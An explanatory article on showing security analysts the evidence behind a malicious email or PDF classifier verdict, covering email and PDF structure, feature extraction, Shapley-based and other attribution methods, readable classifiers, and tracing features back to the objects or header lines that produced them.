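# Showing Analysts the Evidence Behind a Malicious Email or PDF Verdict

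## What an analyst sees when an email or PDF is flagged

Organisations run incoming email and documents through classifiers, which are programs trained on past examples to separate malicious files from harmless ones. The classifier gives each artifact (the email or file, with its headers, attachments and embedded objects) a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. Automatic tools block the obvious cases, and some of the rest go to a security analyst, who has to decide whether the classifier is right.

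Some classifiers come with an explanation tool, which usually lists features, the measured properties that the classifier takes as input, ranked by how strongly each one influenced the verdict. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a tool that draws the ten most influential features as bars, red and to the right for malicious, green and to the left for benign. The feature names include "pdf text keyword view" and "email to domain other". The chart doesn't show which part of the PDF produced a long red bar, so an analyst who wants to know has to open the file in another program and search for it.

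### Triage and its two errors

In triage, an analyst first decides whether to close an alert or promote it for investigation. Analysts close most alerts. In the team that Nyre-Yu and colleagues observed, the classifier raised 2,834 alerts over 79 days of logging, and the analysts promoted 17. They worked from a central incident dashboard that showed the verdict as one of several items, and they had to give a reason for calling something malicious.

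Analysts may find it harder to explain a verdict than to reach one. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a field study with 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC), the unit that watches an organisation's alerts. The employees correctly separated true from false alarms in 83% of cases, using real alarms from their own centre, but seldom gave a correct justification. The sample is small and comes from one centre, but the result suggests that an analyst can be right without being able to explain why. Evidence from the file would help with that explanation.

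A classifier produces a false positive when it labels a benign artifact malicious, and a false negative when it labels a malicious artifact benign. One missed piece of malware can give an intruder a way into a whole network, so security teams tune their systems to be sensitive and accept more false alarms. Each false alarm takes only minutes, but the minutes add up. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) link poor alarms to analyst burnout. They say an analyst can validate an alarm quickly only if it is explainable, as well as reliable, analytical, contextual and transferable. However, Kokulu and colleagues (2019), cited in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, argue that false positives do not much affect a centre's operation.

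Even a very accurate classifier can fill a queue with false alarms, because malicious files are rare. Alani and Damiani (2026), in *RIT-PDFMal-2026*, trained a PDF classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.18% and a false-negative rate of 0.9%. If a hypothetical company received 100,000 PDFs a day, 100 of them malicious, the classifier would catch 99 of those and flag about 180 of the 99,900 benign files, so nearly two alerts in three would be wrong. The true share of false alarms could well be higher, because Alani and Damiani measured their rates on a collection in which almost half the files were malicious and the benign ones came from a crawl of public websites rather than from company mailboxes.

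The files that reach an analyst are also harder to classify than average, because existing tools have already removed easily detectable malware. Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that detectors with high overall accuracy often contradict each other on the files that remain. A classifier's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often it is right on the files in an analyst's queue, which are the only ones the analyst needs explained.

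### What an email contains

An email has a header and a body. The header is a list of named lines, such as From, Reply-To and Subject. A standard called MIME lets the body hold several parts, such as plain text, an HTML version, images and attached files.

The From line has a display name, usually a person or company, followed by an address. The most important part of the address is the registrable domain, such as "example.com" in "accounts@mail.example.com", because it normally identifies who controls the address. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sender can write anything in the From line and that some mail programs show only the display name. The Reply-To line sets where replies go, which can differ from the From address.

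Three standards let the receiving server check a sender. SPF compares the sending server's IP address with a list that the domain's owner publishes. DKIM verifies a cryptographic signature attached to the message. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain in the From address, and it lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails. All three check only the domain, so an attacker who registers a domain can pass every check and still put any company's name in front of the address.

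The visible text of a link can also differ from its target, and the text displayed in an email can differ from the text in its HTML. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a button that reads "Download SSA Document" on screen but has the digits 33191 hidden between the letters in the HTML. A classifier that takes the raw HTML as input therefore gets different text from what an analyst sees in the rendered message.

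The following email is invented, and later sections return to it as the supplier email:

```
From:      "Norbury Fasteners" <billing@parcel-notes.example>
Reply-To:  norbury.accounts@quickpost.example
Subject:   Invoice 4471, payment needed today

Please settle the outstanding balance by 3 pm today or we must
hold your next delivery. Reply to this message for bank details.
```

Norbury Fasteners is a real supplier to the example company. The message comes from parcel-notes.example, a domain unrelated to Norbury, and replies go to an address at a third domain. It has no link or attachment, and it passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC because the sender owns parcel-notes.example. If the classifier misses a fraudulent message like this, the company may pay a thief. But suppliers do hire outside billing firms, so the message could be legitimate. If it is and the analyst blocks it, a supplier goes unpaid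 and a delivery is late.

The supplier email asks for a reply, which was uncommon in the phishing emails that Park and colleagues analysed. Of 2.9 million distinct emails from June 2025 to June 2026, 73.0% asked the recipient to follow a link, 13.6% to telephone or send a message through another service, 3.0% to reply by email and 1.2% to open an attachment. In total, 18.2% asked only for something other than following a link, and checking web addresses alone does not cover those emails. Park and colleagues recommend that defenders treat reply addresses, phone numbers, attachments and cryptocurrency wallet addresses as main signals alongside links. The emails came from reports to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. Park and colleagues removed exact duplicates but did not group near-identical messages, so a large campaign counts many times. The percentages are therefore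 only a rough guide to phishing in general.

### What a PDF contains

A PDF is structured more like a small database than a printed page, and it has four parts. The header gives the PDF version. The body holds numbered objects, such as pages, images, fonts, scripts and embedded files. The cross-reference table lists where each object begins. The trailer, at the end, points to that table and identifies the root object, called the catalog, through which a viewer reaches everything else.

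*Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (Maiorca and Biggio, 2017) describes a PDF as a graph of objects. Most objects are dictionaries, which are lists of named entries. Each name begins with a slash, and an entry can refer to another object by number. Large content such as images, page text or a long script is usually stored in a block of data called a stream. Streams are often compressed, which makes them unreadable in a text editor.

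Some entries make the viewer act. Alani and Damiani list the ones that attackers commonly misuse:

- /OpenAction and /AA start an action automatically, for instance when the document opens.
- /JavaScript and /JS hold or point to script code.
- /Launch opens another document or program.
- /URI connects to a web address.
- /EmbeddedFile carries another file inside the PDF, which can be an executable program.

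All of these have honest uses. A form may run a script to clear its fields, and almost any report contains web addresses.

The second running example, also invented, is the blank-page PDF. Simplified, it looks like this, where "5 0 R" means "see object 5":

```
%PDF-1.7
object 1   /Type /Catalog   /Pages 2 0 R   /OpenAction 5 0 R
object 2   /Type /Pages     /Kids [3 0 R]  /Count 1
object 3   /Type /Page      /Contents 4 0 R
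object 4   (an empty stream: nothing to draw)
object 5   /S /JavaScript   /JS 6 0 R
object 6   (a compressed stream: the script)
trailer    /Root 1 0 R
```

A PDF viewer starts at the trailer and follows /Root to the catalog in object 1. The catalog's /OpenAction entry leads to object 5, which runs the JavaScript stored in object 6. The person who opened the file sees one blank page. The file contains no fonts because it has no text.

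A program that edits a PDF can leave the old content in place and append new objects, a new table and a new trailer at the end, so the file can contain objects that no viewer will ever load. Maiorca and Biggio compare how two kinds of analysis tool handle this. PDFiD counts keywords in the file without checking how the objects connect, so it can report a script that never runs. PeePDF rebuilds the tree of references from the trailer down and marks the suspicious actions at the ends of its branches. An analyst would do well to look at the keyword count first and then check the tree.

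Malicious PDFs do not always contain anything like this. In Park and colleagues' collection, 4.8% of the emails carried a PDF, and those PDFs were mostly plain lures: 73.2% posed as an invoice or payment notice, and 83.8% asked the recipient to make contact outside email, nearly always by telephone. In 79.0% of the emails with a PDF, the request appeared in the PDF but not in the message. Park and colleagues examined the visible content and did not look for scripts, so their figures do not show how many of the files also carried code. In a fake invoice, the analyst needs to find a visible sentence and phone number rather than a hidden object like the one in the blank-page PDF.

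### From artifact to features

Most classifiers cannot process a PDF directly. A program called a feature extractor first converts each file into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the classifier uses only those numbers.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways of turning a PDF into a row of numbers. PDFRate, an early detector, uses metadata such as file size, author name and creation date, along with the counts and positions of chosen keywords. SL2013 and its successor Hidost use structural paths, which are the chains of entries that lead from the PDF's catalog to its objects. Each path is recorded as 1 if the file contains it and 0 if it does not. SL2013 uses 6,087 paths, the most common in a collection of 658,763 files. It doesn't record any other path, so a path outside that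 list cannot affect the verdict, however unusual it is.

Alani and Damiani stay close to the first approach. Their extractor produces 42 values per file, mostly keyword counts and simple measurements. The blank-page PDF would give the following values for four of these features and one structural path.

| Feature | Value | What the number records |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 1 | The string /JavaScript occurs once |
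| JS | 1 | The string /JS occurs once |
| pages | 1 | The document has one page |
| contains_text | 0 | The file has fewer than 50 characters of text |
| path /OpenAction/JS | 1 | A script hangs from the catalog's opening action |

An empty form template with a script that fills in today's date could produce the same five numbers, because the row records that a script exists but not what it does. The row also omits the object numbers, so an analyst can't trace "JavaScript = 1" back to object 5. They can't trace contains_text = 0 to any place in the file, because it records the absence of text.

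The numbers may be rescaled before they reach the model, which makes them even harder for a person to recognise. The re-creation of PDFRate that Tong and colleagues used subtracts the average from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation, so a page count of 1 may enter the model as a negative fraction. Security researchers call the difference between what a feature measures and what it means to a person the "semantic gap". Feature names do not close this gap. In the paper by Nyre-Yu and colleagues, model maintainers complained that "pdf text keyword view" could mean several things to someone who had not helped to build the model.

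Email classifiers use a wider range of inputs. Material Security's *Message analysis*, the documentation for a commercial product, reports more than 2,000 signals per message, covering authentication results, language, HTML structure, links, attachments and the history between sender and recipient. For the supplier email, a feature might record that the Reply-To domain differs from the From domain (1), that authentication passed (1), that the message has no links (0), or that this address has never written to the company before (1). The last of these would come from the company's mail records, so an analyst could not find it in the email itself.

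Other classifiers take the text itself as input. The simplest kind counts words and ignores their order. Each feature is a word an analyst can read, such as "today", "balance" or "bank", but any meaning that depends on word order is lost. Park and colleagues give the example of "I give you money" and "you give me money", which a word-counting model would treat as similar because they contain nearly the same words. A language model processes the words in sequence and can tell the two apart. Park and colleagues used one, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to label the theme, requested action and impersonated organisation in each email. On 1,000 messages that two researchers had labelled by hand, it scored between 0.984 and 0.990 on F1, a measure that combines missed and wrong labels (1 is perfect). Every message in that test was already known to be phishing, so the test didn't measure how well the model distinguishes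 phishing from legitimate mail.

With such models, the analyst can easily locate the evidence, because every word has a position in the message. Interpreting it is harder, because there is no longer a named property like "Reply-To differs from From" that someone designed and could define. The supplier email is suspicious as a piece of writing because it combines a deadline, a threat and a request to reply for bank details, not because of any single word.

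### Three questions about a flagged file

An explanation of a verdict can answer three questions, and much confusion comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

Attribution methods are meant to explain a verdict by scoring how much each feature influenced it. For the blank-page PDF, the JavaScript count might score highest, followed by the lack of text.

Located evidence is the exact object, header line or passage in the artifact that gave a feature its value. In this PDF, it is object 6, which holds the script, and the chain of references from the catalog that triggers the script. In the supplier email, it is the Reply-To line.

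Whether the evidence shows malice depends on what the script does, or on whether Norbury Fasteners really has hired a billing firm. An explanation can correctly identify the script that led to the verdict even if that script turns out to be harmless. A classifier can also be right about the file for a poor reason. The analyst has to settle whether the evidence shows malice, often by reading the script or calling the supplier on a number already on file.

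The hypothesis behind showing located evidence is that analysts will judge a verdict faster and more confidently when they see the script or header line next to it than when they see only feature names. Practitioners interviewed by Nyre-Yu and colleagues expected this, but the interviews did not measure it.

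## Scoring which features drove the verdict

Before a tool can show an analyst the script or header line behind a verdict, it has to work out which features moved the classifier's score. It gives each feature an attribution, which is positive if the feature pushed the score towards malicious and negative if towards benign.

The obvious approach is to remove a feature and see how far the score falls, but this goes wrong when features work together. Take three features of the blank-page PDF: JavaScript present (J), automatic action present (A) and fonts absent (F). Suppose a classifier gives these malicious scores when it has only some of the features to go on:

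| Features available | Malicious score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| J | 0.50 |
| A | 0.20 |
| F | 0.20 |
| J and A | 0.80 |
| J and F | 0.70 |
| A and F | 0.30 |
| J, A and F | 0.95 |

Together the features raise the score from 0.10 to 0.95, a gain of 0.85 to divide among them. Removing one feature at a time from the full set lowers the score by 0.65 for J, 0.25 for A and 0.15 for F, a total of 1.05. Adding each feature on its own to the empty set raises the score by 0.40 for J, 0.10 for A and 0.10 for F, a total of 0.60. Neither total equals 0.85 because a script and an automatic action raise the score more together than they do separately, and removing features counts that joint effect twice while adding them singly leaves it out.

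### Sharing out the score with Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem in 1953 for games in which several players earn a joint payoff. His method adds the players in every possible order, notes how much each one contributes on joining, and takes the average. With three features there are six orders:

| Order of adding | J adds | A adds | F adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| J, A, F | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
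| J, F, A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A, J, F | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A, F, J | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| F, J, A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| F, A, J | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.533** | **0.183** | **0.133** |

The three averages add up to 0.85, as they should. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

```
φ(i) = Σ  [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ]  ×  [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]
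```

Here φ(i) is the attribution of feature i, M is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are available. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For J, the calculation is:

```
φ(J) = 1/3 × (0.50 − 0.10)     nothing before J
     + 1/6 × (0.80 − 0.20)     A before J
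     + 1/6 × (0.70 − 0.20)     F before J
     + 1/3 × (0.95 − 0.30)     A and F before J
     = 0.533
```

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this calculation into wide use under the name SHAP. They proved that, among methods that explain a verdict as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The attributions add up to the model's score. A feature that is missing from the input gets zero. A feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are.

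J's attribution of 0.533 is its fair share of the total, including part of its joint effect with A. An analyst can easily misread it as the amount the score would drop without the script, but that drop is 0.65, from 0.95 to 0.30 in the table of scores. A bar chart shows J and A as separate bars, so the analyst cannot tell from it that the classifier reacts to the combination.

### What leaving a feature out means

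The calculation above assumed that the classifier can produce a score from J alone. Most real classifiers can't, because they need a value for every feature. A tool therefore has to fill the gaps, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three ways of doing so:

- Insert one fixed reference value, such as zero or the average.
- Copy values from a set of background files, whatever the known features are, and average the resulting scores.
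- Average only over files that match the known features.

The choice matters when features occur together, as the counts of /JavaScript and /JS do in the blank-page PDF. Suppose the tool leaves out the /JavaScript count and keeps JS = 1. If it copies the missing count from ordinary background files, it builds rows with JS = 1 and JavaScript = 0. Few real files have that combination, so the classifier's score for such a row may be meaningless. If the tool copies only from files with JS = 1, nearly all of them also have a /JavaScript count above zero, so leaving that count out barely changes the score. However, this matching approach can give credit to a feature the classifier ignores because it tends to occur alongside one the classifier uses.

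Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the matching approach, but they often assume the features are independent to make the computation practical, which amounts to copying values freely. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches agree only when the features really are independent.

A feature's attribution also depends on which background files are used. For a classifier that adds up weighted features, Lundberg and Lee treat the features as independent and give each one's attribution as its weight times the difference between its value in this file and its average in the background files. Suppose such a classifier adds 0.60 to the score when a PDF contains JavaScript. If 5% of the background files contain JavaScript, the attribution is 0.60 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.57. If the background is a quarantine folder in which 70% of files contain it, the attribution for the same PDF falls to 0.60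 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.18, even though the classifier and the verdict are unchanged.

A chart of attributions is hard to interpret unless it specifies the background, which is the set of examples the file is compared against. An analyst who wants to know why a file stands out from the company's normal mail needs a background of normal mail. If the tool uses its mixed training set instead, the attributions explain how the file differs from a mix of malicious and benign examples.

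### Computing the scores for real classifiers

The number of sets to score doubles with each added feature, from eight for three features to 2^42, or about 4.4 trillion, for the 42 features that Alani and Damiani extract from a PDF. Practical methods avoid scoring every set, and they differ in how much access to the classifier they need.

**TreeSHAP** works only on models built from decision trees, such as random forests and XGBoost. Each tree tests a file's features in sequence until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced an algorithm that goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of all feature sets would reach each leaf. Where a tree tests a feature that is left out, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training files that took it. This version therefore uses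 the training set as the background.

TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly, but it needs the complete trees. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. For 100 trees of depth ten, with at most 1,024 leaves each, this is about 10 million steps. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) removes one factor of D, which could make the calculation up to ten times faster at that depth. For boosted trees such as XGBoost, tools usually divide up the model's raw score, not the probability calculated from it, so an analyst should not read the bars as percentages.

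SHAP on a tree ensemble is still current practice for PDFs, and Alani and Damiani applied it to their XGBoost detector in 2026. Across many files, the /JavaScript count had the most influence, followed by the absence of text and then file size, with a small size pushing the verdict towards malicious. They judged this ranking consistent with human experience but did not test it with analysts. An analyst can follow up a /JavaScript count by looking for the script, but a small file size doesn't point to anything they can open and inspect.

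**LIME**, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, usually by setting some features to zero or deleting some words, and asks the classifier to score each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those scores and uses the weights of that model as the attributions. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, write the fitting step as a weighted least-squares problem:

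```
choose the linear model g that minimises
Σ  π(copy) × [ f(copy) − g(copy) ]²
```

Here f is the classifier, and π gives each copy a weight that depends on how much it differs from the original. In the running example, we can treat the eight scores as the scores of eight copies. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting linear model has coefficients of 0.538 for J, 0.188 for A and 0.138 for F. This ranking matches that of the Shapley values, but the linear model gives the full file a score of 0.90 instead of 0.95 because a sum of individual effects cannot reproduce the joint effects.

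Lundberg and Lee found weights that make this kind of fit produce Shapley values, and they named the method Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP forces the linear model to match the scores for the empty set and the full set exactly. In the three-feature example, it weights the other six copies equally, and the fit gives Shapley values of 0.533, 0.183 and 0.133.

LIME and Kernel SHAP both run the classifier once for each altered copy of the file, often hundreds or thousands of times for one explanation. If the tool picks the copies at random, a second explanation of the same file can give slightly different scores.

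**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a method for neural networks. It needs the network's gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each input changes. The tool starts from a baseline input, often all zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients along the way:

```
r(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of  ∂f( b + α(x − b) ) / ∂x(i)  dα
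```

In this formula, r(i) is the attribution of feature i, x is the real input, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (at the baseline) to 1 (at the input). Suppose a smooth model uses the following formula, which reproduces all eight scores in the example:

```
f = 0.10 + 0.40J + 0.10A + 0.10F + 0.20JA + 0.10JF − 0.05JAF
```

Along the straight line, J, A and F all equal α, and the gradient for J is 0.40 + 0.30α − 0.05α². Its average between 0 and 1 is 0.533, the same as the Shapley value. This match depends on the formula. Another network could give the same eight scores but curve differently between them, and its attributions would differ. The calculation also relies on inputs such as "half an automatic action", which no PDF contains.

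A program approximates the integral with a sum, often over 50 to a few hundred steps, so one explanation takes little compute. The method does not suit tree ensembles, because their scores change in jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The zero baseline causes a problem for PDFs. If a feature counts fonts and the blank-page PDF has none, the feature's value is already 0. LIME changes nothing when it sets that value to 0, and in integrated gradients the first bracket, x(i) − b(i), is zero. Neither method can then credit the lack of fonts, even if it decided the verdict. The running example avoids this problem because F is 1 when fonts are absent.

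**LEMNA** comes from Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, who designed it for security classifiers. They argued that LIME's single linear model fits such classifiers poorly, for two reasons. The boundary between malicious and benign can curve sharply even close to the file in question, and neighbouring inputs, such as consecutive bytes of a program, often matter only in combination. LEMNA also scores altered copies, but it fits a weighted mixture of several linear models and explains the verdict with the one that fits best near the file. An added constraint limits how much the weights of neighbouring inputs can differ, so that they tend to rise and fall together:

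```
f(x) ≈ Σ  π(k) × [ β(k) · x + ε(k) ]                for k = 1 to K
with   Σ  | β(k, j) − β(k, j−1) |  ≤  S             for each k
```

K is the number of linear models, π(k) the weight of each, β(k) its list of feature weights, and ε(k) random error. The smaller S is, the more similar the weights of neighbouring features must be. For their PDF malware classifier, a neural network with 135 features, Guo and colleagues chose a very large S because PDF features are fairly independent and their order in the list means little. For PDFs, LEMNA therefore mostly adds the mixture of models. LEMNA needs only the classifier's scores, and each explanation used 500 copies and took about 10 seconds.

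Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the PDF classifier. For each wrong verdict, they found the five most misleading features, made a few new training examples with random values for those features, and retrained the model. On 3,000 files, false negatives fell from 28 to 10 and false positives from 13 to 5. The new examples seem to come from the same errors that were then recounted, so the improvement could be smaller on unseen files. This kind of repair helps the model's developers, but it doesn't show that LEMNA's output helps an analyst judge a single alert better.

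Warnecke and colleagues point out that a security system often computes verdicts and explanations in the same place, so the explanation tool can use the model's internals. This access favours TreeSHAP for tree ensembles and integrated gradients for neural networks. A company that rents a classifier as an online service may receive only a score. It could still use LIME on an email by deleting words and resubmitting the text, but for a PDF it would need either a service that accepts altered feature values or a way to build real files with those values.

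### Word scores in an email

The same methods can score the words of an email. In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, Sajad (2025) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on a public collection of about 18,650 emails and applied three methods to its verdicts. LIME used 1,000 altered copies per email, SHAP used 500 runs of the model, and integrated gradients used 100 steps.

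One test email warned of unauthorised actions on an account and threatened legal escalation unless the recipient confirmed their identity within 30 minutes. The standard version of the classifier called it phishing with 0.99 confidence. These were the six highest-ranked words under each method, where a plus sign means towards phishing:

| Rank | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
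| 1 | your +0.0542 | your +0.0273 | your +0.1448 |
| 2 | identity +0.0352 | your +0.0263 | failure +0.1383 |
| 3 | unauthorized +0.0280 | minutes +0.0225 | your +0.1279 |
| 4 | to −0.0269 | account +0.0224 | security +0.1197 |
| 5 | confirm +0.0172 | unauthorized +0.0213 | team +0.1153 |
| 6 | result +0.0166 | security +0.0152 | to +0.1047 |

"Your" appears twice in two of the columns because the email contains it twice. It ranks first under all three methods, ahead of "unauthorized" and "identity". "To" also ranks near the top for two of them, but LIME scores it as evidence against phishing and integrated gradients as evidence for it. The scales differ between methods, so only the signs and the order are comparable.

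Attribution methods often disagree like this. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A later section covers how to test which scores reflect the model.

The word "your" may well actually influence the classifier. Phishing emails often talk about the recipient's account, password or payment, while many legitimate emails in a training collection discuss meetings and reports. A word slightly more common in phishing can help a classifier across thousands of messages, even if it isn't suspicious in any one of them.

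Sajad's other examples show that the word "your" helps little with a single decision. In a set of six emails, LIME ranked it first in two phishing emails that the classifier caught, one that it missed, and a genuine security alert that it wrongly flagged. An analyst who saw "your" highlighted could not tell those cases apart. The word also gives the analyst nothing to check, whereas a highlighted request for a card number would let them check whether the sender is entitled to ask for it.

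A language model processes words in context, so when LIME deletes "your" from "confirm your identity", the score mixes the effect of removing the word with the effect of changing the phrase around it. Some language models also split words into fragments, so SHAP's ten highest scores for this email include one for "es". Scores for whole phrases would be more meaningful to an analyst. LEMNA's constraint on neighbouring inputs is meant to help with this, and Guo and colleagues give the example of highlighting "not worth the price" in a review instead of "not" alone.

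The scores can also shift when the message barely changes. Sajad misspelled a few words in the test email and deleted "security". The standard classifier still labeled it phishing, with 0.96 confidence, but the integrated gradients score for one "your" fell from +0.1448 to −0.4934. The scores were steadier for a second classifier, which Sajad had trained on deliberately corrupted text, and "your" still ranked first under every method.

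For the supplier email, a text classifier like Sajad's might highlight "today", "balance" or "bank". It could score the mismatch between the From and Reply-To domains only if its input included those header lines. Sajad's classifier also accepts at most 256 words or word fragments, so a request for money beyond that point would not affect the verdict and could not appear in the explanation.

### Classifiers whose rules can be read

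All the methods so far add an explanation to a classifier that is too complicated to follow. Another option is a classifier whose own rules are readable, the simplest being a decision tree. For the blank-page PDF, the path through a tree might be "JavaScript count above 0, fewer than 50 characters of text, therefore malicious". The tree reaches its verdict by following that path, so the path explains the verdict exactly.

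Some researchers use a decision tree only to help explain a larger model. In *PDF malware detection*, Hossain, Deb and colleagues (2024) classified PDFs with a random forest, then built a decision tree to produce rules that people can read. The rules come from the tree, so when it classifies a file differently from the forest, they don't explain the forest's verdict.

Jaiswal and Granmo (2026), in *Leveraging Interpretable Tsetlin Machine for PDF Malware Detection*, tried a different kind of readable classifier. A Tsetlin machine learns a set of clauses, each of which joins yes-or-no conditions with AND and NOT. An invented clause for the blank-page PDF would be:

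```
JavaScript present  AND  automatic action present  AND  NOT fonts present
```

A clause is active when all its conditions hold, and it then casts one vote for or against a class. The class with the higher total wins:

```
C(j) = (all required conditions hold) AND (all negated conditions fail)
score = Σ  w(j) × C(j)        with w(j) = +1 or −1
```

The detector used 250 clauses and capped the total at 15 votes in either direction. A NOT condition can directly show that a feature is absent, which LIME and integrated gradients may miss.

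Jaiswal and Granmo tested the detector on Alani and Damiani's collection after removing 8,966 duplicate samples, all but 86 of them malicious. That left 13,149 benign and 2,222 malicious files. The Tsetlin machine classified 98.02% of the test files correctly, compared with 97.37% for XGBoost and 94.41% for a single decision tree, so a readable classifier did not have to be less accurate overall on this collection.

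Accuracy does not show how the two models' errors differed, however. The Tsetlin machine missed 7.0% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the benign ones. Jaiswal and Granmo's averages for XGBoost imply that it missed about 3.4% and wrongly flagged about 2.5%. A security team most concerned about missed malware might still prefer XGBoost, although changing either model's threshold could reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

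The removal of duplicates also casts doubt on the much lower error rates that Alani and Damiani reported for XGBoost. They split the files at random, so copies of the same malicious sample could have ended up in both the training and test data. The two studies also balanced their training data differently, so duplicates may not explain the whole gap.

The clauses are readable, but an analyst working through an alert queue may not be able to read them quickly. The detector splits each numerical feature into as many as 15 ranges, so a clause may refer to a range of file sizes or object counts rather than a simple condition such as "JavaScript present". Several clauses can also be active at once. To explain individual files, Jaiswal and Granmo show vote totals, a grid of active clauses and a ranked chart of features, which again gives the analyst feature names to read. They did not test these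 explanations with users and list that as future work.

In one of their examples, isEncrypted, which records whether the PDF is encrypted, had the most influence on a benign verdict. In Alani and Damiani's SHAP analysis, the same feature had no influence on XGBoost. Both results can be correct because each describes a particular classifier, not the file.

Tsetlin machines can also classify text. *Clusters are All You Need* (Gao, 2026) reports one that learns readable keywords and, on five datasets, performs about as well as BERT, the larger language model from which DistilBERT is derived. An analyst could follow keywords more easily than DistilBERT's internal calculations, but would learn no more from a keyword such as "your" in a readable rule than from the same word in a LIME chart.

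## Tracing a feature back to the object, header or passage that caused it

A tool needs a record of which part of the file produced the 1 to trace a line such as "JavaScript = 1, +0.53" back to the script itself, and feature extractors usually discard that information. *PDFInspect* (2026), for example, describes an extractor that sets yes-or-no flags for /JavaScript, /OpenAction and /URI and merges them with other measurements into one list of numbers. The extractor has to find a keyword before it sets the flag, but the list doesn't record where the keyword was.

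The extractor can avoid this loss by storing the position when it computes the feature. The whole procedure has six steps:

```
1. Parse     Split the artifact into parts (objects, header lines,
             passages) and give each part an address.
2. Extract   Compute each feature. Store its value and, beside it,
             the addresses of the parts that produced the value.
3. Score     Run the classifier on the values and compute an
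             attribution for each feature.
4. Join      Look up the stored addresses of each feature.
5. Rank      Group the features that share an address and sort the
             groups by total attribution.
6. Display   Show the content at each address, decoded and unable
             to run.
```

The classifier doesn't need to change, because it still receives only the values. Rescaling the values doesn't affect the addresses, because they belong to the feature and not to its value.

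An address must be exact enough to find the part again. For an email, it can be a header line or a range of characters in one MIME part. For a PDF, an object number is a good start, but an edited file can contain two versions of object 5, so the extractor should store the byte range too. For the blank-page PDF, the record might look like this (the byte numbers are invented):

```
feature   JavaScript
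value     1
address   object 5, entry /S, bytes 304–314
```

The grouping in step 5 matters because several features often measure the same thing. Suppose the attributions for the blank-page PDF are +0.20 for the lack of text, +0.16 for the path /OpenAction/JS, +0.14 for the JavaScript count and +0.12 for the JS count. A plain list would put the lack of text first, but the other three features all trace back to object 5 and together account for +0.42, so the script should be at the top of the analyst's screen.

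### Following the script in the blank-page PDF

The JavaScript feature leads to object 5. From there, the tool can follow the references backwards to find what triggers the object and forwards to find the code:

```
trailer    /Root        → object 1
object 1   /OpenAction  → object 5
object 5   /JS          → object 6
object 6   the script, decompressed
```

The analyst can see from this chain that the script runs as soon as someone opens the document and that its code is in object 6. The keyword count would also be 1 if the script ran only when the reader pressed a button, or never ran.

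*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the way a script is connected to the rest of the file helps classifiers separate malicious PDFs from harmless ones that also contain JavaScript. In the paper's example of a malicious file, the catalog's opening action leads to a script in a separate stream, as in the blank-page PDF. In a benign file, a simple script may instead be a short piece of text inside the catalog. This is only a tendency, because a legitimate form could also keep a long script in a stream.

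Their experiments suggest that the connections between objects carry information that the objects alone do not. They built a classifier that takes the graph of objects as input, then inserted malicious payloads into benign PDFs, starting from 500 seed samples. The best version of the classifier detected all the resulting test files. When they replaced the graph with an average over all the objects, it detected none of them, although accuracy on the ordinary test set fell only from 99.93% to 99.92%. An average probably hides one malicious object among many harmless ones. The experiment tested classifiers, not people, so it doesn't show that analysts decide better with a chain of connected objects than with a count.

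Like the keyword count, the chain can't show what the script does, so the analyst still has to read object 6.

### Finding the header lines that disagree

In the supplier email, a high attribution might go to the feature "Reply-To domain differs from From domain". This feature needs two addresses, one for each domain, and the tool should display them together:

```
From:      "Norbury Fasteners" <billing@parcel-notes.example>

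^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^
Reply-To:  norbury.accounts@quickpost.example
                            ^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^
```

Either line would look ordinary on its own. An analyst who sees both can confirm the mismatch in a second or two, then turn to the harder question of whether Norbury uses these domains.

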